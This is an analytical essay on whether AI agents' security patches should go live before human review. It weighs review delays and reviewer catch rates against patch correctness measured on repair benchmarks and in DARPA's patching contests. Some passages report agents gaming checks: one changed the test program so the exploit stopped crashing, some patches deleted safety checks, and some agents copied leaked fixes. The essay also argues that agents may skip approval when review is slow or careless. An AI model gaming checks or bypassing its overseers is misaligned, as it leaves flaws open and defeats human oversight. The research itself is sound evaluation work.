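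Reviewers often accept or reject changes for reasons other than security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security fixes that agents had submitted as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept into the source code. The reasons for rejection included code style, failed tests and too few tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that people had accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that a change's effect on vulnerabilities did not affect whether it was accepted. However, 98.5% of those changes had no net effect on the number of vulnerabilities, so reviewers had few opportunities to show whether they could recognize a change that did.

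An organisation can measure its own d by slipping deliberately wrong patches into the review queue, with a safeguard that stops anyone from installing them. It would need more than a handful of these patches to get a precise estimate. If an engineer catches 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 0.26 to 0.88, and 30 out of 50 still leaves an interval of 0.45 to 0.74.

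### How the delay grows with the number of patches

The shop has to wait five days because its engineer is busy elsewhere. In a larger organisation, the delay may come from other patches in the queue. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of 10 patches a day. If patches arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the average time from submission to decision, in days, is

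1 / (10 − arrivals per day).

With 5 patches arriving a day, the average delay is about five hours. It is 2 days with 9.5 arrivals and 10 days with 9.9. The last increase adds 4% more patches but makes the delay five times as long, because reviewers with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy day. With 10 or more arrivals, the delay keeps growing.

If d is 0.6 and the shop's other figures stay the same, an increase from 9.5 to 9.9 arrivals lowers q* from 0.79 to 0.45. An agent that is right 70% of the time should then wait for approval at 9.5 arrivals but not at 9.9, even though neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed.

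AI has already put this kind of pressure on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. In the simple queue, doubling the load on a team that was busy half the time would make the delay grow without limit.

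The company avoided this largely by having people review less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It would be an especially poor measure for security patches, because developers have no reason to revert a patch if they don't know it left the vulnerability open. The company's changes were also mostly ordinary features and bug fixes, so its experience shows how people review under load but doesn't give a value for d.

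The decline in human review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

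In the 24 interviews conducted for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers with heavy review loads describe pressure that the study links to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The study also quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

An AI-written change may also take longer to review than a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. If each round takes the same effort, a team that can review 10 human-written changes a day can review about 8.9 AI-written ones. If 8.5 changes arrive each day, the average delay rises from 16 hours to more than two days.

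An organisation can shorten the queue without asking anyone to read faster. At 9.9 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 reviews a day to 11 cuts the average delay from ten days to about 22 hours and raises q* from 0.45 to 0.89. Reviewers can also take security patches first. If one in ten arriving changes is a security patch, each then takes about five hours on average, while everything else takes eleven days instead of ten. That would raise q* to 0.97, and very few agents would be good enough to skip approval. Putting security patches first stops helping once agents write so many that they make up most of the queue.

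### Hurried approval

A team can also clear its queue by reading less carefully, in which case d falls along with T. The queueing example assumed that reviewers still catch 60% of bad patches however quickly they work, so it may exaggerate what faster approval achieves. When the chance of a breach during the wait is small, pL is close to λTL, and the break-even rate satisfies

q* / (1 − q*) ≈ (d / T) × B / (λL).

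The case for waiting therefore depends on d/T, the share of bad patches that reviewers catch per day of delay. Halving the delay barely changes q* if reviewers then catch half as many bad patches. The table shows the shop's q* for the range of d derived above.

| Review delay | d = 0.6 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 5 days | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 days | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

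Suppose a team with a ten-day review queue starts skimming patches and cuts the delay to two days. If reviewers still catch 60% of bad patches, q* rises from 0.45 to 0.79, so an agent that is right 70% of the time should wait for approval. If they catch only 20%, q* rises to 0.56, and the same agent should apply its patches without waiting. If they catch less than about 13%, q* falls below 0.45, so the case for waiting is weaker than it was with the slower review.

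Overloaded reviewers can be both slow and careless. If they take ten days and catch 20% of bad patches, even an agent that is wrong three times out of four should apply its patches without waiting for approval. Its bad patches would do great harm, but review would stop few of them and would leave the flaw open for ten days.

In the extreme case, someone approves every patch without reading it. Then d is zero, and any patch with some chance of working should go in immediately. The signature may still be useful because it makes a named person responsible, but he can sign after the installation. (The comment-free approvals that He and colleagues counted are not necessarily of this kind, since a reviewer who reads a patch carefully and finds nothing wrong may also have nothing to write.)

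If an engineer would have to skim a patch to approve it in time, the organisation may do better to install it first and then give the engineer an extra day to review it carefully.

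## Experiments on the correctness of AI-written security patches

The shop should install its agent's patch before the review if more than 61% of such patches are correct. Researchers have measured this rate, q, by giving agents hundreds of known flaws to repair. Their results range from under 50% to almost 90%, and much of the difference comes from which checks the patches had already passed. The shop can discard any patch that fails a check, so it needs the value of q among patches that pass every check it can run.

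### Four ways to check a patch

The simplest check is to replay the PoC, but a patch can pass this check without fixing the vulnerability. *CodeMechanic* describes an agent that had to repair a buffer overflow in a software library. The agent changed the memory sizes in the small test program that fed inputs to the library. The PoC stopped crashing, but the library was as vulnerable as before.

Running the project's existing tests also catches patches that break behavior those tests cover. To test security more thoroughly, researchers use a fuzzer, a program that starts from the proof-of-concept input and automatically generates others to find more that trigger the same flaw. A patch that blocks only the original input will fail on some of them. The strictest check runs harmless inputs through both the patched program and a version with a trusted fix. If the outputs differ, the patch has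 probably changed what the program does.

The shop can replay the PoC, run its tests and look for further attacks, but it has no trusted fix to compare the patch with. Researchers have one because they work with old flaws that developers have already repaired. They can also use the tests that the developers wrote for their fix, which usually specify what the program should do with the input that used to crash it.

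### Patches that pass the existing tests

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written patches on PVBench, a benchmark of 209 flaws from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. Three repair systems tried to fix each flaw five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4. They produced 2,952 patches that blocked the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42%) failed new tests written by the projects' developers.

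One of the flaws was in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two end points. The function gave each argument's type a number and treated a mixed pair as numeric if the two numbers added up to less than 12. A decimal number counted as 5 and an array as 7, so the function treated both as text and crashed. The developers replaced the sum with a direct test of each type, which sends mixed pairs to the numeric code. The AI-written patch instead added a check just before the point of the crash that stops execution with an error message if either argument isn't text.

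Both patches blocked the PoC and passed PHP's existing tests. The developers' new test calls range(9.9, '0'), which also used to crash. PHP's specification allows a number and a text argument together, so the call should return the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The AI-written patch fails this test because it returns an error instead.

Yu and colleagues count this patch as incorrect, and it is incorrect as a permanent fix. But it looks much better to an operator deciding whether to install it tonight. The new check comes directly before the code that crashed, so the calls it rejects appear to be ones that the old version would have mishandled anyway. The patch seems to block the attack without breaking anything that used to work.

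Some patches that passed the developers' tests were also wrong. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes by hand. About 74% had the same effect as the developers' fix, and 16% worked but were slower or harder to justify. The other 10% bypassed a safety check, for example by deleting the line that stops the program when its data are invalid. If the first two groups count as correct, 1,530 of all 2,952 patches were correct, which gives a q of 0.52. If only the first group counts, q is 0.43. With either figure, the shop should wait for its engineer.

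Whether patches that passed the usual tests also passed the developers' tests depended heavily on the flaw. Together, the systems made 30 attempts at each of the 209 flaws. For 59 flaws, none of the patches that passed the usual tests passed the developers' tests, and for 65, all of them did. A team therefore learns little by asking for a second patch and checking whether it also passes the usual tests, since an agent that gets a flaw wrong once will often get it wrong again.

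Newer models do better. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 112 flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Among patches that blocked the PoC, 56% passed the developers' tests with Claude Sonnet 4, 57% with Sonnet 4.5 and 67% with Opus 4.7. The existing tests hardly helped separate good patches from bad ones, because about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

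### Further attacks and harmless inputs

*PatchBench* used stricter checks to test 11 agents on the same 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place just by following the report. These flaws are probably harder than average, since the fix lay outside the reported functions for only 92 of the 300 flaws in another collection.

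The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent couldn't repeat a fix it had seen in training. They also prepared their own reference fix for each flaw, because some of the developers' fixes were wrong or included unrelated changes. Two fuzzers then ran for ten minutes each to generate further attacks and harmless inputs.

The best three agents wrote patches that blocked the PoC in 97% to 98% of the tasks. The patches blocked all the further attacks in 76% to 82% of the tasks, and in 57% to 59% the patched program also behaved correctly on harmless inputs. The agents were OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The table uses these results to estimate q as the share of patches that passed every check among those that passed the checks listed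 on the left.

| Checks already passed | Codex | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoC | 126 of 207 (0.61) | 124 of 209 (0.59) | 121 of 208 (0.58) |
| PoC and further attacks | 126 of 174 (0.72) | 124 of 173 (0.72) | 121 of 161 (0.75) |
| The same, plus existing tests and no memory errors on harmless inputs | 126 of 144 (0.88) | 124 of 144 (0.86) | 121 of 135 (0.90) |

The bottom row is the most useful for an operator, because none of its checks requires a trusted fix. Together they would discard 63 of Codex's 207 patches, all 63 of them wrong, and raise q from about the shop's threshold to well above it. By comparison, *PatchBench* cites a study in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Claude Code and from Team Atlanta's system, an entrant in DARPA's contest, were wrong despite passing every automatic check. An operator's own checks would be somewhat less accurate, because the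 researchers used their reference fix to decide which attack inputs and existing tests should count.

The researchers read Codex's successful patches and found that 7.1% of them, about nine, left part of the cause in place despite passing every check. Counting those nine as failures lowers Codex's 0.61 to 0.57 and its 0.88 to 0.81. The sample of 207 patches is also fairly small. The 95% confidence interval around 0.61 runs from 0.54 to 0.67, so the shop can't tell from the PoC alone which side of its threshold Codex is on.

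For a flaw that attackers are unlikely to find, with an exploit rate of 0.2% a day, the shop's threshold was 0.94. None of the three agents reaches that threshold, even in the bottom row of the table.

An agent that solves fewer tasks can be safer to leave unsupervised. RoboDuck, a system built for DARPA's contest, solved 30% of the tasks, the fewest of any agent. But it can end a run without a patch when the model's confidence is low, and 64% of its patches that blocked the PoC passed every other check, slightly more than Codex's 61%. OpenHands running the older GPT-5 blocked the PoC in 96% of tasks, but only 44% of those patches passed every other check. For the shop, giving up is better than delivering a bad patch, because it only means waiting for the engineer.

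Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks Codex solved only from 59% to 62%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

### Open flaws and changed behaviour

The shop's model separates c, the chance that a patch closes the flaw, from h, the chance that it does harm. Of Codex's 207 patches that blocked the PoC, 33 let a further attack through. Another 48 blocked every attack but changed the program's behaviour or failed its tests. From these results, c is about 0.84 and h, which includes both kinds of failure, is about 0.39.

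The most common mistake was a check that covered too little. In RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex enlarged one buffer just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still overflow others. In Assimp, which imports 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the program then returned a model with a different number of faces. Buttercup, another system from the contest, removed a flaw from nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

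At least 19 of the 33 patches that did not fix the flaw behaved normally on every harmless input, so the shop's customers would not have noticed a problem.

With the single rate of 0.61, installing the patch now and waiting cost the shop about the same. Using c and h separately favors installing now. With c at 0.84, installing now avoids about $160,000 in expected breach losses, while the engineer's review would prevent about $117,000 of harm, so installing now is about $43,000 cheaper. The single rate is too strict here because most of Codex's bad patches still blocked the known attacks.

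This advantage may be overstated, because the fuzzers had only 20 minutes to find attacks. *PatchBench* manually reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none really fixed the vulnerability. If attackers could get past all 18, and the nine faulty patches that had passed every check, c would be 0.71 and h would be 0.43. Installing now would then save the shop only about $5,000.

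### Attacking the patch before accepting it

An AI agent can search for attacks more cleverly than a fuzzer. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes an exploit for a reported flaw and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program. Each successful attack becomes a test for the next patch, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

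The experiment covered 101 published flaws in Java, C and C++ projects and used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. The new attacks all worked, but the system didn't check how different they were from the original, so some may have been only variations of it. The attacker succeeded about as often in later rounds as in the first, although few runs got that far.

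To test the final patches, the researchers wrote 324 further attacks that the official fixes block and hid them from both agents. On average, patches that an agent wrote in one pass blocked 78% of the hidden attacks per flaw, and patches from the full contest blocked 85%. One-pass patches blocked every hidden attack for 65 of the 101 flaws, and contest patches did so for 76. If a patch counts as correct only when it blocks every hidden attack, and the few runs that produced no acceptable patch count as failures, c rises from 0.64 to 0.75. The average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is negligible compared with the sums in the shop's calculation.

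For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers demonstrated an attack that still worked after the developers' official fix. One of these flaws was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its 2016 fix rejected any file whose path didn't begin with the path of the target folder. A file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" passed the check, because its path also begins with the path of "target". The developers fixed this in 2025.

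The 101 flaws aren't a random sample, and the researchers call the gaps candidates, although developers later closed 14 of them. But 40% is far above Li and Paxson's estimate that 7% of security fixes are incomplete. They counted only the faults that developers had noticed and corrected. An engineer who replaces the agent's patch with his own may therefore leave the flaw open more often than the historical records suggest.

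In the same experiment, two people independently read the 99 patches that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which model or setup had produced them, and rejected one. Yet 22 of the 98 accepted patches let at least one hidden attack through. Even if the rejected patch also left an attack open, the reviewers caught only 1 of 23 such patches, or about 4%. They were asked to look for unwanted changes, weakened security code and new risks, but weren't asked to search for remaining attacks, so 4% isn't a fair estimate of what a security engineer would catch. The result is still another reason for the shop's engineer to attack the patched page himself.

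The experts in Wang and colleagues' study saw differences between patches that tests had missed, but expert judgment is also imperfect, because experts don't always agree on what is correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches for ordinary bugs and all agreed on only 118.

Another way to get better patches is to limit what the agent may write. *CodeMechanic* lets the agent add only a guard in front of a dangerous memory access. The agent works out which memory the program may use at that point, and the guard shuts the program down before it can access anything outside those limits. If the agent has found the right limits, an attacker who could have taken over the machine can now only crash the program.

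On 101 real bugs, this method's first attempts produced 48% more patches that blocked the proof-of-concept exploit than the better of two unrestricted agents. In a manual audit, it also produced more than three times as many patches that did the same as the developers' fix. The guard can still cause an outage whenever someone tries the attack, so it suits systems where a breach would do much more harm than a stoppage. It works only on bugs that make a program read or write outside a block of memory, so it wouldn't help with the shop's command injection.

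### From a failed check to an outage

None of these experiments measured how many faulty patches would cause trouble in use. Of the 207 Codex patches that blocked the PoC, 48 appeared to close the flaw in testing but failed on behaviour. q is 0.61 if all 48 would cause trouble for an operator and 0.84 if none would. The shop's q could be anywhere in this range, depending on which functions its customers use.

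Many failures would probably go unnoticed by users, because the harmless inputs came mainly from fuzzers, which tend to produce strange files that few real users would send. Some of the developers' tests in PVBench also compare the exact wording of an error message, so a safe patch that rejects a bad file in different words would fail. But a patch can pass every test and still cause an outage because it conflicts with the operator's settings or slows the program down under heavy use.

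Even experts often can't tell whether a change in behaviour is a fault. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches for ordinary software issues, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. With 260 of the patches, the program behaved differently on some input than it did with the reference fix. The auditors examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the requirements were unclear.

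Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues report that when researchers wrote additional tests for 500 such issues, 53 received tests that required some peculiarity of the reference fix. This seems to have been less of a problem for *PatchBench*, since the manual review of Codex's 18 patches found none that the output comparison had wrongly rejected. But the researchers reported that review for only one agent, and for only 18 of the 48 patches that blocked every attack but failed on behaviour.

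Much less is known about patches that introduce new flaws. The experiments with PatchBench's 11 agents checked for new memory errors on harmless inputs. On average, the agents passed this check in 96% of tasks, and Codex passed in 98%. That suggests such errors are uncommon, but an attacker wouldn't use only harmless inputs, and many security flaws involve no memory error. For example, if the shop's agent saved invoices in a public folder, this check would miss it.

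A patch can also contain a protection that works only when the program is built in certain ways. Yu and colleagues give an example from LLVM, a set of tools for building programs. The AI-written patch tried to detect when a sum had become too large to store by checking whether the result was smaller than one of the numbers added. C++ lets compilers assume that such an overflow never happens, so the compiler may remove the check. A test on one build therefore doesn't show whether another build has the protection.

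An attacker may also be able to write a bug report that misleads an agent into producing a harmful patch, but none of these experiments tested agents on such reports.

### Memorised fixes and leaked answers

An agent may repair an old flaw easily because its model saw the developers' fix during training. To estimate how common this might be, *PatchBench* scores how similar the agents' patches are to the developers', comparing the changed lines and the structure of the code around them. On the 300 older flaws, where Codex blocked the PoC 97% of the time, about 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers'. When the same models worked without an agent's tools and saw only the vulnerable code, 11% of their patches were nearly the same.

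A patch may closely match the reference fix because the model remembered it, or because the flaw has one obvious repair, which an agent that can read the whole project is more likely to find. On the 213 rewritten flaws, fewer than 2% of patches from three of the agents closely matched the reference fix. But those flaws were harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the reference fix, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier similarity came from memory. The rewritten flaws are still the better guide for the shop, because no model can have seen the fix for the shop's private invoice page.

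Agents can also find an existing fix while they work. Le and colleagues watched an agent with web access read a bug description, look up the bug and download the developers' fix. Another agent searched the project's change history and copied the repair for an earlier version of the same bug. In a third case, the researchers had accidentally left the official patch in a folder that the agent could read. Access to these fixes makes an agent look more capable than it would be on a new flaw.

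Other mistakes make agents look worse than they are. When an agent adds its own test to a file that the developers also changed, the evaluation software may fail to insert the developers' test and then record a correct patch as a failure. Le and colleagues found that such collisions could affect up to about 32% of cases in a single run. They also traced long delays to a hidden safety check in Claude Code that waited two minutes for an unavailable model before every command. In a timed test, these delays could easily look like a lack of skill.

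The results also depend on whether the agent can read the proof of concept (PoC). Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 62 flaws in Go projects, with and without the PoC. Without it, 43 patches blocked the PoC, and 26 of those passed the developers' tests. With it, 59 patches blocked the PoC, but only 30 of those passed the tests. The agent solved slightly more flaws with the PoC, but the share of PoC-blocking patches that were correct fell from about 60% to 51%.

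The PoC became a weaker check because the agent had already used it to write the patch. Wu and colleagues describe a similar effect with ordinary bugs. Among patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed AI-generated tests, 22% failed hidden tests. After the model revised its patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed them, but 25% of those passing patches failed the hidden tests.

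The shop can avoid some of this by testing the patch against exploits that the patching agent has never seen. The agent needs one PoC to understand the flaw and test its work, but the engineer or a separate agent could write several others. For the invoice page, one exploit might put a semicolon after the order number, while others use a line break or another character that starts a new command. If the patch blocks all of the hidden exploits, the shop has better evidence that the flaw is closed than it would get from replaying the original PoC.

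## Autonomous patching systems in competition and in use

Wrong patches carried no penalty in those experiments. DARPA has run two contests in which machines patched software without human help and lost points for slow, broken or wrong patches. The scoring rules imply how often a patch must be correct for applying it to break even, and these rates are mostly far below the shop's break-even rate of 61%.

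### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven machines met in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Each ran its own copies of the same network services, which the organisers had written for the contest and given hidden flaws. A machine had to repair its own copies and break into its rivals'. The final lasted 96 rounds, and DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the basic formula for each service:

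score = availability × security × evaluation.

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains the three terms. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 as the machine broke into more of its rivals' copies. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the service still worked.

To measure availability, the organisers tested the patched program and compared the results with the original's, which gave a functionality score. They also measured the increases in memory, processor time, response time and file size, counted file size at a quarter of its value, and based a performance score on the worst of the four. The availability score was the lower of the two scores. A slowdown of up to 5% was not penalised. In the qualifying round the allowance was 10%, and a program that used twice the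 original's memory or processor time scored zero.

A machine that replaced a program scored zero for that service for one round, and its rivals could download the replacement and search it for flaws. Price and colleagues wanted the lost points to resemble the cost of downtime in a real business.

These rules imply a value for q*. Suppose a rival is breaking into a service every round, N rounds remain, and evaluation stays at 1. Leaving the flaw open earns N points. Replacing the program earns nothing in the first round and then 2 points a round if the patch is good. If a bad patch leaves the flaw open but does no other harm, it earns 1 point a round, so replacing the program pays when

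q > 1 / (N − 1).

With 11 rounds left, that is 10%. If bad patches stop the service completely and the machine never corrects them, the condition becomes q > N / (2(N − 1)), or q > 55% for N = 11.

However, most services were never attacked. The machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. A machine always lost 2 points by patching a service in advance. If it waited for a break-in before replacing the program, it lost nothing unless an attack came, and then it lost 1 point in the round of the attack and 2 in the round when the service was offline. With a 24% chance of attack, waiting lost an average of 0.73 points. Patching in advance would have been better only if the machine needed more than about six rounds to respond. This calculation ignores the points that a successful attacker gains. Price and colleagues likewise conclude that patching only after an attack would have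 produced higher scores.

The shop should not copy this rule. In the contest, a break-in halved one service's points only until the flaw was closed. The shop would lose its $2 million in a single break-in, however quickly it patched afterwards.

### How the machines decided when to patch

Price and colleagues describe three teams' rules without naming the teams. One machine generally replaced a program only after signs of a break-in, and then never replaced it again. It left the replacement in place even when the organisers' feedback showed that it didn't work, because the team had at the last minute removed the code for handling such feedback.

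A second machine replaced all but three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them. If a replacement performed badly, the machine went back to the original. It sometimes undid good patches this way, because a different service was using up the shared processor. Anyone who automates rollback can make the same mistake. A third machine replaced half of its programs regardless of attacks, and generally uploaded another replacement if the first did badly.

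In interviews after the event, some teams said the lost round made them postpone replacements and avoid replacing the same program twice. Most also avoided putting a filter in front of a service, the equivalent of the shop's firewall rule, because they couldn't predict how much it would slow the service.

The same teams had faced the opposite incentive in the qualifying round. The organisers attacked all 131 programs themselves, and a machine scored nothing for a program unless it blocked at least one of those attacks. Any patch with some chance of working was therefore worth submitting. The main difference between the two rounds was the chance that someone would attack an unpatched flaw.

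Some teams also found ways to score well that would have no value in a real business. The organisers had padded the small programs with useless data and calculations so that an ordinary patch would not look like a large slowdown. Teams removed the padding and used the room this left for general-purpose defences, which the organisers had hoped to discourage. Other teams misjudged the performance penalty because the organisers had not said exactly what they measured. fuzyll complains in *the only winning move* that even the overall scoring formula was hard to find in print.

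Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced. This is mildly reassuring, but the programs were much smaller than most real network services, and patches may have introduced flaws that no rival exploited during the final.

### The price of a wrong patch in the AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2025 used real open-source projects in C and Java, into which the organisers had planted most of the flaws. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours. Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a successful patch earned

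6 × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

points, which is 6 at the start and 3 at the deadline. To succeed, it had to stop every known attack on the flaw, including attacks that rival teams had found, and pass the organisers' functional tests.

A team's total for each project was then multiplied by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its points for that project, and a team with three quarters wrong lost 32%. Patches that didn't build or that left the flaw open counted as wrong. A patch that built but failed the functional tests earned nothing and did not count as wrong, because developers normally correct such patches after seeing the test results.

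Suppose a system has earned 2 points for proving a flaw and has a patch ready. A correct patch adds 6 points. If the patch leaves the flaw open, r falls to one half and the system loses 0.125 points. Submitting is worthwhile if 6q > 0.125(1 − q), where q is the probability that the patch is correct, so q needs to exceed only about 2%. This calculation leaves out points for linking a patch to its proof. A second or third wrong patch loses more points, but submitting a patch in the contest often made sense even when installing it would have been reckless for the shop.

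The table shows that the results differ widely between teams. It uses data from *SoK*, a 2026 study of the AIxCC final by organisers and members of three teams.

| Team | Final place | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 37 | 31 (84%) |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Theori | 3 | 63 | 20 (32%) |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 60 | 14 (23%) |
| Shellphish | 5 | 11 | 11 (100%) |
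| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Of the 202 patches, 99 (49%) were correct. But Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 incorrect ones, and 82% of the other five teams' patches were correct. *SoK* traces the two teams' low rates to bursts of invalid patches on one or two projects, probably because their systems wrote patches in parallel without removing the surplus. So a low rate here reflects a team's submission strategy as much as its system's ability to write correct patches.

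That strategy lost Theori 16.3 points for wrong patches and wrong proofs combined. Without the accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, which won $3 million for second place. Theori received $1.5 million for third.

Shellphish was the most cautious team. Its system tested each patched program with a fuzzer for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting a patch. It earned an average of 4.9 points per correct patch, compared with Team Atlanta's 5.5, so its patches evidently came later. All 11 were correct, although *SoK* warns that this may partly reflect which flaws Shellphish patched.

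Extra checks could easily be worth the delay. If a system's patches are right 80% of the time, further tests that take a tenth of the available time would need to raise that rate only to about 84% to break even.

Three teams also let their systems submit patches for suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger, but under stricter rules than for other patches. Theori's system held them for at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its patches for proven flaws had been succeeding. Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. An operator could similarly let patches for proven flaws go live at once but delay those for suspected flaws.

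Most teams lost more points to system failures than to bad patches. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until their systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one project's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its software for submitting patches. Even the winning system silently failed on every project based on one Java library. *SoK* estimates that fairly simple methods, applied reliably, would have earned a place in the top three. A business that relies on an automatic patcher therefore needs an alarm for when the patcher stops working, since a flaw can stay open indefinitely if everyone assumes the patcher is handling it.

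### How many flaws the systems found and patched

DARPA reports that the organisers planted 63 flaws. Together, the seven systems found 54 (86%) of them and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%.

Older accounts give the number of planted flaws as 70, the figure on the slides the programme's manager used to present the results (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). With that total, 77% of the flaws were found and 61% were patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 and left the other counts unchanged. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) still gives the 77%, and wrongly applies it to the 43 flaws patched instead of the 54 found. DARPA's own text also wrongly describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". That percentage is the share of all planted flaws, while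 the share of identified flaws is 80% (43 of 54).

The 80% is closer to the relevant number for an operator who already knows about a flaw and doesn't need to find it. But it doesn't measure how often patches are correct, because a flaw counts as patched if any one of seven systems fixed it, no matter how many wrong patches the others submitted.

Patches took an average of 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal, though neither DARPA nor Carney specifies when the measurement begins. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. On Carney's slides this is the cost per success, and a success can be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a correct grouping of these, so it isn't the average cost of a patch.

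Carney gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched. This includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven teams working on the same ones. The $152 figure is hard to reconcile with that total, because it would require almost 2,400 successes and *SoK*'s tables contain only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed. The lower figure may count duplicates or leave out some of the spending. Even $8,300 is small compared with the shop's expected breach loss of $190,000, so the cost of writing a patch matters little in deciding whether to wait for approval.

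### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

*PatchBench*'s range of 16% to 38% for wrong patches that passed every automatic check combines two figures from *SoK* that measure different things.

In the final, 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches (16%) failed, even though its system had already run the usual automatic checks on them. The true share of bad patches may be higher, because the scoring rules didn't count a patch as wrong if it built and then failed the organisers' functional tests, whereas an operator would certainly count one that broke a service.

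The 38% comes from a laboratory test. The researchers gave Claude Code, running the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working attack and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. It wrote patches for 53 of them that built, stopped the attack and passed the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches and found that 20 of the 53 were wrong. A simpler agent taken from Team Atlanta's system did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57.

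A flaw counted as solved if any of three runs produced a correct patch, so the chance that a single patch was wrong was probably above 38%. Members of Team Atlanta helped write the study, but the contest figures come from the organisers' database.

Some of the wrong patches would be very hard to notice in use. One patch to a library that unpacks archives was supposed to stop files from landing outside the target folder, but it also rewrote the links inside each archive as full paths when it should only have checked them. A patch to a network proxy added a single instruction that made part of the encoding code unreachable. For programs stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

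Team Atlanta's patches, at 84%, would easily meet the shop's 61% threshold, while Claude Code's, at 62%, would only just meet it. Neither reaches the 94% needed for a quiet flaw.

In the laboratory test, writing patches was also much cheaper than checking them. All of Claude Code's runs cost $120 in total, while checking the results by hand took one person-week, or about 45 minutes per flaw.

### How PatchIsland chooses a patch

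PatchIsland, the patching part of Team Atlanta's system, has several AI agents that can each write a different patch for the same flaw. Kim and colleagues had to decide which one to submit when their system could test only whether a patch was plausible.

Kim and colleagues designed their system to accept the first patch that passes its checks. A central program sends each new crash to several workers. Each worker runs its agents one at a time, moving to the next if an agent fails to produce a passing patch. The researchers decided against having another AI model judge the candidates because the extra coordination would give the system more ways to fail.

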